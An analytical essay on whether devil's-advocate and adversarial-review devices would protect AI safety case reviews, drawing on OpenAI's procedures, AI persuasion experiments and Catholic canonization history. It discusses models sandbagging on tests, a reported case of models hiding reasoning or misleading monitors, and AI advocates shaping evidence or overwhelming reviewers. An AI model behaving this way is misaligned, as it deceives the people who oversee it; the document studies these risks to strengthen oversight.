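# Institutional devices against persuasive advocacy, and whether they would work in the review of AI safety cases

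## Who argues, who objects and who decides in a safety case review

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and armed forces write safety cases before they build, buy or switch on something that could kill people, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to adopt the practice. The party that writes the case nearly always wants it to be accepted. Courts, regulators, churches and intelligence services have long had to judge arguments from people with a similar interest in the outcome, and they have developed devices to protect their decisions: an official whose job is to object, opposing lawyers, separation between those who argue and those who judge, independent committees, and red teams (groups told to attack a plan, estimate or argument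 from outside the team that produced it). Whether any of these would help with AI depends on how safety cases are reviewed and where a persuasive author can distort the review.

### A small safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by researchers at York. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had assured safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case instead requires the company to state what outcome it has achieved and explain why its evidence is enough.

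*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal to bring the method to AI, gives a safety case four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", evidence, arguments that connect the evidence to the objectives, and a scope that states the conditions under which the case holds. The reader is to presume that the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. The paper also sketches a case for a familiar kind of model, one the public can use over the internet. The version below simplifies that sketch and adds a doubt at the end.

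- **Top claim.** The model, open to anyone with a free account, does not pose an unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- **Subclaim 1.** The model cannot at present give the help that such an event would need, even to a user who tries hard to get it. *Evidence:* scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, all below red lines chosen after consulting experts, and a report by outside red-teamers.
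- **Subclaim 2.** The model will not gain that ability while the case is in force. *Evidence:* a forecast of how far better prompting and added software could improve it within a year, which the red lines leave room for.
- **Defeater.** The model may have recognised the tests as tests and held back.

A defeater is a stated doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step of a safety case. Although it is listed last, this one undermines two subclaims. If the model held back, its low scores don't show that it lacks the ability, so subclaim 1 loses its main support. Subclaim 2 does too, because the forecast starts from the same scores. The developer then has to either answer the doubt, for instance by training the model directly on similar tasks and checking that its scores do not jump, or withdraw the case.

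### The three roles at an AI company in late 2026

Three roles recur wherever someone must rule on a partisan argument. The advocate argues for approval, and may be the developer, its staff, or an AI system that writes or supports the argument. The objector's job is to find and state what is wrong with the argument. The judge decides whether to approve. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, an independent third party such as an auditor typically reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes one body both reviews the case and decides.

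*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, describes the company's own version in some detail. It argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success; "frontier" models are the most capable ones.) OpenAI would require only this documentation, which should ideally develop into full safety cases. Those remain an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI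 does ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which is the doubt in the example above.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure in the most detail. After the training team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The advocate, the objector and the judges therefore all work for OpenAI. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

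By November OpenAI was saying it had already introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. But the language on oversight is loose. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the advisory group could only recommend under the April 2025 risk framework, and management made the final decision.

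In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The dismissals led to a public dispute over how freely internal objectors can object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been normal a month before. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell from the two statements why the researchers were dismissed, but the dismissals may have much the same effect on the next person asked to write a dissent report whichever side is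 right.

Outside evaluators have begun to act as objectors, though in a limited way. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman, chief executive of its main rival, OpenAI, said his company would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place six people in the company for four months to test four claims that are effectively subclaims of a safety case: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including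 the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall well short of the access Altman had promised.

None of these arrangements gives anyone outside the company the decision, and OpenAI's own proposals for public standards do not change that. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that the September proposals would not automatically create licensing, compulsory review before release or any approval requirement. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covered a further proposal, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. That proposal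 leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

### Why a document written to persuade is hard to review

Under the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quoted in 2024, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". The first two adjectives describe the effect on readers, who can judge both at once, while validity takes work to establish. A skilled writer can make a case compelling and comprehensible even if it isn't valid.

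Much of the evidence in an AI safety case also consists of searches that found nothing. For example, a red team may have tried and failed to break the safeguards, or testers may have looked for a dangerous ability and not seen it. AISI observes that this evidence should be trusted only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable, such as that the red team was capable and had good reason to try. The reviewer therefore has to judge the people who searched as well as what they reported, and usually relies on the developer for information about those people.

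Safety engineers use the term "paper safety", as Feakins and colleagues explain, for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise and merely confirms a decision. They think current AI safety cases could end up this way because so many concentrate on the moment of deployment. The developer finishes the model, tests it, finds no fault and then argues that it is safe because the tests found none. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument for its safety. A reviewer who sees an AI case only at the end has little to examine except the tests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they discuss, goes further. He holds that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to collect evidence than to build arguments on it. Feakins and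 colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, made a more basic objection in 2011. People trying to show that a system is safe look for signs that it is and read ambiguous results in its favour, whereas people trying to show that it is dangerous look elsewhere and read the same results differently. This confirmation bias doesn't require dishonesty. A reviewer who starts from a safety case adopts its question (does this evidence establish safety?), its list of hazards and its selection of data, and so comes to share the author's bias before checking any step of the argument. Leveson's remedy was to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

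A good reply, drawn largely from Buhl and colleagues, is that a company that writes no safety case still has reasons for thinking its product safe. Those reasons stay in people's heads and in the unstated assumptions of its policies, where nobody can challenge them. Writing the argument out step by step lets developers and outsiders look for faults in it. The defeater in the small case above was easy to state because subclaim 1 rests openly on test scores. If the company had only announced "we tested the model thoroughly", an objector would have had much less to challenge.

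The reply holds for faults in the steps the author wrote down. It is weaker for hazards the author never listed, because an explicit argument draws readers' attention to what it contains. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz seems to have a similar concern about OpenAI's guidelines. He worries about "the enumeration pattern" and doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The reply also depends on somebody reading the document as an attacker would. Leveson's remedy and the defence of explicit argument are therefore compatible, and OpenAI's dissent report combines them, at least on paper.

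Experience in other industries does not establish how well the combination works. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Leveson's argument gives reason to doubt practitioners' judgment, so their approval is weak evidence against that argument.

### Three advantages of a stronger advocate

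So far the advocate has been a human team with a normal interest in getting its product approved. Suppose instead that an AI system writes the safety case, or helps the developer write it, and argues far better than the people who object or decide. "Better" can mean three different things, and each requires different protection.

An advocate with a presentation advantage argues more persuasively than the objector from the same facts. For example, both sides may have the same report, which shows that safeguards stopped 97 out of 100 attacks. The advocate describes the 97 in a way that makes the judge feel the objector is quibbling about the other three. Experiments that compare AI persuaders with expert humans are mainly evidence about this advantage.

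An advocate has a hidden-flaw advantage when it can build an argument whose flaw the objector cannot find. An AI system might write a 300-page case that depends entirely on one false statistical assumption, phrased so naturally that no human reader questions it. This advantage does not come from eloquence. The judge might be able to see the flaw if somebody pointed it out, but nobody has found it.

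An advocate has an evidence advantage when it shapes or selects the tests and records everyone else relies on. A developer might run twenty evaluations and build its case on the twelve that came out well.

Of the three, only the evidence advantage already has a visible basis in current practice. OpenAI has proposed setting capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and has published its own models' scores. InfoCom reports that the scores come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. The AI system itself may also shape the evidence. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays claims from unnamed Axios sources that some advanced internal models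 had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or of producing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. This account is anonymous and second-hand, and it gives no indication of how often this happens. If it is right, a safety case that cites clean reasoning records relies on evidence that the system under review produced and may have distorted.

### What it means when no objection succeeds

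A short calculation shows how much a judge can conclude when a review ends without a successful objection. Let *p* be the chance, before the review, that the system is safe. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that the objector finds a fatal flaw when there is one. The recognition rate, *r*, is the chance that the judge accepts a real flaw as fatal once the objector has stated it and the advocate has replied. Assume that the case for an unsafe system always contains a fatal flaw and, for now, that the judge never upholds a false objection.

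A safe system then always comes through. An unsafe one fails only if the objector finds the flaw and the judge accepts it, which happens with probability *dr*, so it comes through with probability 1 − *dr*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system is safe when no objection has been upheld is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *dr*)).

This example uses 200 systems, half of them safe, so *p* = 0.5. The rates in the table are illustrative; nobody has measured them for AI safety cases.

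| *d* | *r* | Unsafe systems stopped (of 100) | Unsafe systems that come through | Chance that a system which comes through is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 | 19 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 82 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 | 82 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 0.56 |

When both rates are high, the review raises the judge's confidence from 0.5 to 0.84. If either rate drops to 0.2, the figure is about 0.55, and the judge has learned almost nothing from the review. Only the product of the two rates matters, so a high rate cannot make up for a low one. In the last row, the objector finds every flaw, but the judge is still hardly better off. A presentation advantage lowers *r*, because the advocate's reply talks the judge out of a sound objection, while a hidden-flaw advantage lowers *d*.

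OpenAI's rule that any one of several leaders can veto a run is, in these terms, an attempt to raise *r*. Suppose three leaders each have only a 0.2 chance of recognising a real flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one recognises it is about 0.49, and with *d* at 0.9 the final figure rises from 0.55 to 0.64. If the same reply persuades all three, the extra vetoes add nothing. Colleagues who read the same document and hear the same rebuttal are probably closer to the second case.

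A judge who worries about being wrongly persuaded might side with objectors more often. This raises *r*, but it also leads the judge to reject some safe systems. Let *f* be the chance that a safe system is rejected because of a false objection. The formula becomes *p*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *dr*)), which equals *p* when *f* equals *dr*. A judge whose suspicion does not distinguish good objections from bad ones is therefore no more confident that an approved system is safe than before the review, and approves fewer systems.

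An evidence advantage can lower both rates, because the objector searches a record that the advocate has arranged and the judge has no independent data to check an objection against. It can also distort *p*, because the judge's starting figure for a new AI model comes largely from the developer's own tests. If the developer left out bad results, the tests might justify a prior of 0.5 when the full set would have justified 0.3. Even with both rates at 0.9, the review would then leave the judge with a probability of 0.84 instead of the correct 0.69.

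## AI persuaders against expert human persuaders

A presentation advantage can lower the recognition rate only if AI systems argue better than the people who might object. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this between October 2025 and May 2026. AI models and people, including some very good arguers, tried to persuade strangers by text chat. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team, based at Oxford and AISI, registered its plans before collecting the data. It published the paper in June and has since revised it.

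### The measure and the results

Three of the experiments dealt with political attitudes. Each participant read one of ten statements about British policy and answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. One statement was that the state pension age should rise even if people in demanding jobs have to work into their late sixties. The average answer was the participant's attitude score. The participant then chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

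Scores can change between two sittings for reasons other than persuasion, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the shift in scores beyond the control group's shift. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, had an effect of about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
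|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten statements themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's, so even the best humans in them don't seem to have been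 more persuasive than the AI.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked other participants to do the same. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence. In the revised version, the AI's effect is more than three times the canvassers'.

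When the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, the shifts in attitude had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and there was no detectable effect on donations. This fading offers little protection in a safety review, because the persuasion only has to last until the judge signs the approval.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, which was designed to narrow the gap, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained more checkable facts. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence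 interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then limited one version of the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

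Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI's advantage comes largely from how much information it can deliver. Slowing it cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as far. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

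This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. The restriction changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered. It also changed the number of claims, which the researchers did not vary separately. Their counts don't quite fit this explanation either. Coaching gave the debaters 1.6 extra claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. The chat software also held the humans back, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Someone with a week to write a dissent report would not have that handicap.

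The result is still encouraging for safety reviews, because a reviewing body can control length, as courts already do by limiting pages and speaking time. But the restriction only brought the AI down to the level of coached, world-class debaters, and few objectors are that good. In a comparison across experiments, even the slowed AI moved people about twice as far as the random laypeople did.

### Are the more persuasive messages less accurate?

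A flood of claims would worry a reviewer less if they were all true. In an earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims that 19 models had made to some 77,000 British adults. The checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

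The models tended to be less accurate under the conditions that made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use many facts and pieces of evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16.0%. Those conversations contained about 22 claims instead of five or six. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, rather than about one.

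The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but its persuasiveness did not significantly change. They also detected no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Perhaps models pushed to produce many facts make false claims because they run out of true ones. Greater persuasiveness does not always come with lower accuracy. One kind of additional training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. If false claims add little to persuasion, an objector who catches an AI advocate in one may not undo much of the advocate's effect.

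Political statements have no agreed right answer, so these experiments cannot show how easily an AI persuades people of something false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, chosen partly because people often get them wrong. Participants answered the questions, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed an AI with a record of good advice 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the consistently wrong AI 48% of the time, and the consistently right one was no more persuasive, at 38%.

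Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made the AI more persuasive only when participants were already very confident of their answer. This suggests that *r*, the recognition rate, is low, at least among laypeople. Safety reviewers also resemble the participants who got no feedback, because a wrong approval may not be discovered for years, if ever.

### Would expert reviewers be harder to persuade?

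The people being persuaded in these experiments were mostly members of the public or students. They worked alone and had minutes to judge a political issue, decide on a small donation or answer a short quiz question. A safety reviewer has a technical argument to examine, colleagues to consult and usually much more time.

Participants in the Hackenburg experiments also heard only one side. No debater replied to the AI in front of them, so nobody knows how much of its lead would remain after a competent reply. In *This House Debates AI*, where human opponents did reply, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. But Llama is an older model, so the format may not be why it did no better.

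Knowing more about an issue may reduce the AI's advantage. Its lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 points among those at the 25th. The difference is modest, and a well-informed member of the public still knows much less than a specialist.

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI tried to persuade expert reviewers of a safety case or any comparable technical argument. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and concerns advice rather than deliberate persuasion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with an AI's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI's answer was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if they judged that it had no supporting citation, but only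 35% of the time if they judged that it had one. Some who already agreed with the AI may have been readier to see support, but the 35% figure is still worrying for reviewers of safety cases.

In another medical experiment, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Neither study gave the clinicians an objector or weeks to deliberate, but both suggest that expertise alone is not a reliable defence.

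Some observers think the experiments exaggerate what AI persuaders can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, calls the set-ups contrived and notes that the donations were fractions of a pound. Linch puts AI persuasion in general somewhere between the median person and the median professional, mainly because its reach and visible effects are much smaller than the experiments suggest. That is a good reason for doubt about elections or advertising, where a persuader must first get people's attention, but it matters less for a safety review, because the reviewer's job is to read the advocate's case. Linch also thinks that practical and ethical constraints may keep experiments from drawing out all that the models can do, so the experiments could instead understate their abilities.

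An AI advocate can also use its answers to reviewers' questions to persuade them further. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants worked on a business problem with GPT-4 and tried to check its recommendation by challenging it. The model defended its answer with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and then with a widening mix of appeals. The study was observational and had no control group, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so current systems may respond differently. The researchers advised checking facts outside the chat. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues independently support limiting conversation with the model, since they found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. Reviewers could therefore put their questions to an AI advocate in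 writing, limit the length of its replies and test the answers without its help.

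## The devil's advocate in Catholic canonization

The Catholic process for declaring saints has included written objections and replies since the seventeenth century. Until 1983, anyone who wanted the Church to declare a dead person a saint had to answer objections from an official called the Promoter of the Faith, better known as the devil's advocate. The Church normally beatifies a candidate first, which permits veneration in a particular place or religious order, and later canonizes them, which extends veneration to the whole Church. Canon lawyers call the proposal and its proceedings a cause, and those who bring one are usually devoted to the candidate.

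### How the office worked

*The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015), a doctoral thesis in canon law, describes how the office developed gradually. Popular accounts credit Pope Sixtus V with creating it in 1587. He set up the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled causes, in January 1588, but his founding document does not mention a promoter. Over the next few decades, church prosecutors took on the promoter's task one cause at a time. Urban VIII required written objections in 1630 and appointed the first permanent promoter, Antonio Cerri, a year later.

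The procedure reached its most detailed form in the Church's 1917 code of law. It followed a principle canon lawyers call "three in judgment," in which one person argues for, another argues against, and a third decides. A postulator promoted the cause and an advocate argued it. The Pope appointed a Promoter General to oppose it, so this objector did not owe his post to the advocate's side. Cardinals and other officials gave their opinions, and the Pope made the decision.

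The objector's work began while the Church was still collecting evidence. A local promoter drew up the questions for witnesses and called witnesses whom the postulator had not proposed. In the later inquiries that Rome ordered, the Promoter General sent the questions under seal. The postulator could not attend the hearings and saw the testimony only after they ended. When the postulator's side condensed the record into a summary, one of the Promoter General's deputies checked it against the original. These rules limited the postulator's advantage in evidence, because he could not decide alone what witnesses were asked or which parts of their answers reached the judges.

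The Promoter General then wrote his objections, and the advocate wrote a reply. On the main question, whether the candidate had shown heroic virtue or died a martyr, the exchange continued over three meetings, the last before the Pope. At each meeting the promoter could raise new objections and the advocate could answer them. Under the code, both sides were to be brief and clear.

Suppose a woman recovers from a serious illness after praying to the candidate, and the advocate presents this as a miracle. The promoter might object that the illness sometimes clears up by itself. The advocate replies with medical testimony that it does not clear up by itself at such a late stage. At the next meeting, the promoter might accept this but point out that the woman had prayed to two people, so nobody can say whose intercession cured her. Gray lists natural explanations and doubts about whom the patient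 had invoked among the objections open to the promoter.

Sometimes the objector raised no objections. In 1610 Paul V canonized Charles Borromeo, a reforming archbishop of Milan. The official acting as promoter, Giovanni Battista Spada, said he had nothing to say against the arguments for canonization. At that time the promoter did not have to invent objections or raise minor ones. The judges could not tell from Spada's silence alone whether the case was strong or he had not looked hard enough.

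Later writers described a heavier duty. Burtsell wrote in *Advocatus Diaboli*, an older encyclopedia entry, that the promoter had to write down "all possible arguments, even at times seemingly slight". Noval, a canon lawyer whom Gray quotes, allowed the promoter to admit plainly true facts, but advised him to raise even slight difficulties on the important questions, because difficulties that seem slight at first often turn out to be serious.

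The promoter could not judge a cause, and the Pope could decide against him, so he did not have the veto that people sometimes attribute to him. However, Burtsell reports that no important step was valid without the promoter or his deputy, and that the promoter could insist that the judges consider any objection. Molinari, in *Devil's Advocate* (New Catholic Encyclopedia), says that the Church abandoned several promising causes because nobody could answer the promoter's objections satisfactorily. He refers to statistics on this but gives no figures, so it is unclear from the entry how often it happened.

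An unanswered objection could stop a cause because refusal was the default. Nobody has a right to have a candidate canonized, as Gray points out, and the Church wanted a high degree of certainty before it acted. If the judges were unsure, they could leave the candidate's status unchanged.

The office also relied on the objector being about as skilled as the advocate. Urban VIII required the promoter to come from the college of consistorial advocates, a body of Vatican lawyers, and by 1678 only members of that college could argue for a cause. Under the 1917 code, a lawyer who wanted to argue for causes could train under the Promoter General's deputy. The two sides therefore knew the same law and much the same tactics.

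### What John Paul II changed in 1983

*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983), which reformed the canonization procedure, kept the devil's advocate, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, but gave him different work. Many accounts say incorrectly that John Paul II abolished the office. The Promoter chairs the meeting of theologians who assess a cause, votes in it and writes the report on it. He then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote.

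New officials called relators took over much of the preparation. A relator studies the cause with a collaborator from outside the department and writes the main dossier, known as the Position. John Paul II wanted a procedure that met the standards of modern historical research, and bishops had often asked for a simpler one. The new procedure resembles an academic inquiry more than a trial. The former objector is now partly a judge, and the relator who compiles the dossier is also the official best placed to find problems in it.

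People inside the Church describe the change differently. Molinari writes that the promoter no longer acts as a legal adversary, and Gray notes that the law no longer explicitly requires him to oppose the cause. Alberto Royo Mejía, the promoter interviewed in Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day 'devil's advocate' in the process of canonization* (2024), thinks the idea behind the office has not changed. He also says relators now identify the difficulties first, so a cause is already "very refined" when it reaches him.

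These accounts are compatible if the promoter still looks for weaknesses but nobody has to argue against the candidate through several rounds. That would still be a substantial loss, because a promoter who receives a refined file may not see the doubts that others settled while refining it. Gray sees benefits in the newer historical methods but argues that the Church should also keep using adversarial argument.

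### Did the loss of an adversary produce more saints?

The number of saints rose steeply under John Paul II, so the reform looks like a natural experiment in removing an objector. In *Martyrs and Confessors*, McCleary and Barro (2022) counted beatifications and canonizations, mostly from 1588 onwards, and separated martyrs, who were killed out of hatred for the faith, from confessors, who lived virtuous lives but were not martyred.

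| Period | Confessors beatified | Confessors canonized | Martyrs beatified | Martyrs canonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 | 108 | 64 | 872 | 18 |
| 1801–1900 | 56 | 42 | 474 | 49 |
| 1901 to John Paul II | 123 | 88 | 737 | 86 |
| John Paul II (1978–2005) | 312 | 81 | 1,034 | 403 |
| Benedict XVI (2005–2013) | 95 | 42 | 774 | 2 |
| Francis (2013 to early 2022) | 78 | 50 | 1,322 | 849 |

Popes canonized about one confessor a year between 1901 and John Paul II's election. John Paul II canonized about three a year, and his two successors more than five. The figures for martyrs vary much more because one decision can add a hundred names. Groups killed in Korea, Vietnam and China account for 321 of the 403 martyrs whom John Paul II canonized. Of Francis's saints, 813 were the martyrs of Otranto, an Italian town that Ottoman forces attacked in 1480 (Cummings 2025, *Pope Francis canonized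 942 saints during his papacy*). The Church had beatified them in 1771, when the promoter still had an adversarial role.

Beatifications of confessors are a better test, since they mostly involve individuals and come earlier in the process. They began to rise before the reform. *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009* (Barro and McCleary, 2011), an earlier study, gives totals from which the rates before and after 1983 can be calculated. John Paul II beatified 26 confessors from his election in October 1978 to the end of 1982, or about six a year. From 1983 he beatified 293, or about thirteen a year. Earlier popes in the study had averaged two a year or fewer. The rate had therefore roughly tripled from its previous peak while the promoter was still an adversary, and it roughly doubled after the reform.

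The loss of the adversary might explain some of that second increase, but other rules changed around the same time. McCleary and Barro report that the 1983 reforms cut the number of miracles needed at each stage from two to one and the waiting period after a candidate's death from fifty years to five. John Paul II's constitution contains neither number, although historians generally treat both changes as part of the same reform.

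The shorter wait seems to have had little effect on confessors. Barro and McCleary found that 16% of beatifications from 1983 to 2009 took place within fifty years of the person's death, up only slightly from 13% before 1983, when popes sometimes ignored the rule. Even without these quick cases, the later period had nearly eleven beatifications a year.

The change to the miracle requirement is harder to dismiss. Proving one miracle is presumably much easier than finding and proving two, and the data are not enough to separate this effect from that of the change in the promoter's role. But the miracle requirement cannot be the whole explanation, because martyrs need no miracle for beatification and their numbers rose too. The Church beatified about 5 martyrs a year up to 1977 and 40 a year under John Paul II.

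Some of the increase in martyrs came directly from papal policy. Paul VI had held back causes from the Spanish Civil War until fifty years after the deaths. John Paul II began beatifying those killed in the war in 1987, and they make up 471 of his 1,034 martyrs. *John Paul II's Canonisation Policy* (Ciciliot, 2018) argues that the pope used saints as an instrument of government. He favoured candidates who suited his campaign to revive Christianity in Europe, and officials hurried causes from countries he planned to visit.

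Benedict XVI's record also suggests that a pope's preferences matter. He kept the 1983 procedure, with minor changes, so the promoter's role was much the same as under John Paul II. Yet Barro and McCleary found that Benedict canonized people at a significantly higher rate, even after they allowed for the many beatified candidates he had inherited. They also found that, since about 1900, popes have tended to name more saints in regions with larger Protestant populations, which they interpret as a response to competition.

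Barro and McCleary conclude that standards fell under both popes, since the two named more people than the statistical model would predict from the supply of candidates and each region's religious make-up. Lower standards would produce this pattern, but so would a pope who wanted more saints and put more effort into finding and investigating good candidates. The data cover only successful causes. It would help to know what share of causes failed before and after 1983, and why, though this would not establish which candidates deserved to fail.

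Royo suggests another way the change could have raised the number of saints. Under the old system, he says, causes got stuck in "a very tight funnel" because the promoter had to study them all. Relators now share the work. If the promoter mainly slowed causes down, moving work away from him could have produced more saints without letting through a larger share of unworthy ones. Similarly, a single overworked objector in safety reviews might delay sound and unsound cases alike, so a fall in approvals after a company appoints an objector would not by itself show that the objector was finding flaws.

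The canonization record therefore gives little support to the claim that removing the objector caused the surge. It also doesn't show that the office was useless, since Molinari's abandoned causes are some evidence that objections mattered.

### Assigned and sincere objectors in experiments

Laboratory experiments offer a cleaner comparison because researchers can add an objector and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It compares participants who received only an expert's recommendation with others who also received a formal critique of it. The critique led to better decisions overall, which supports assigning somebody to object when otherwise nobody would.

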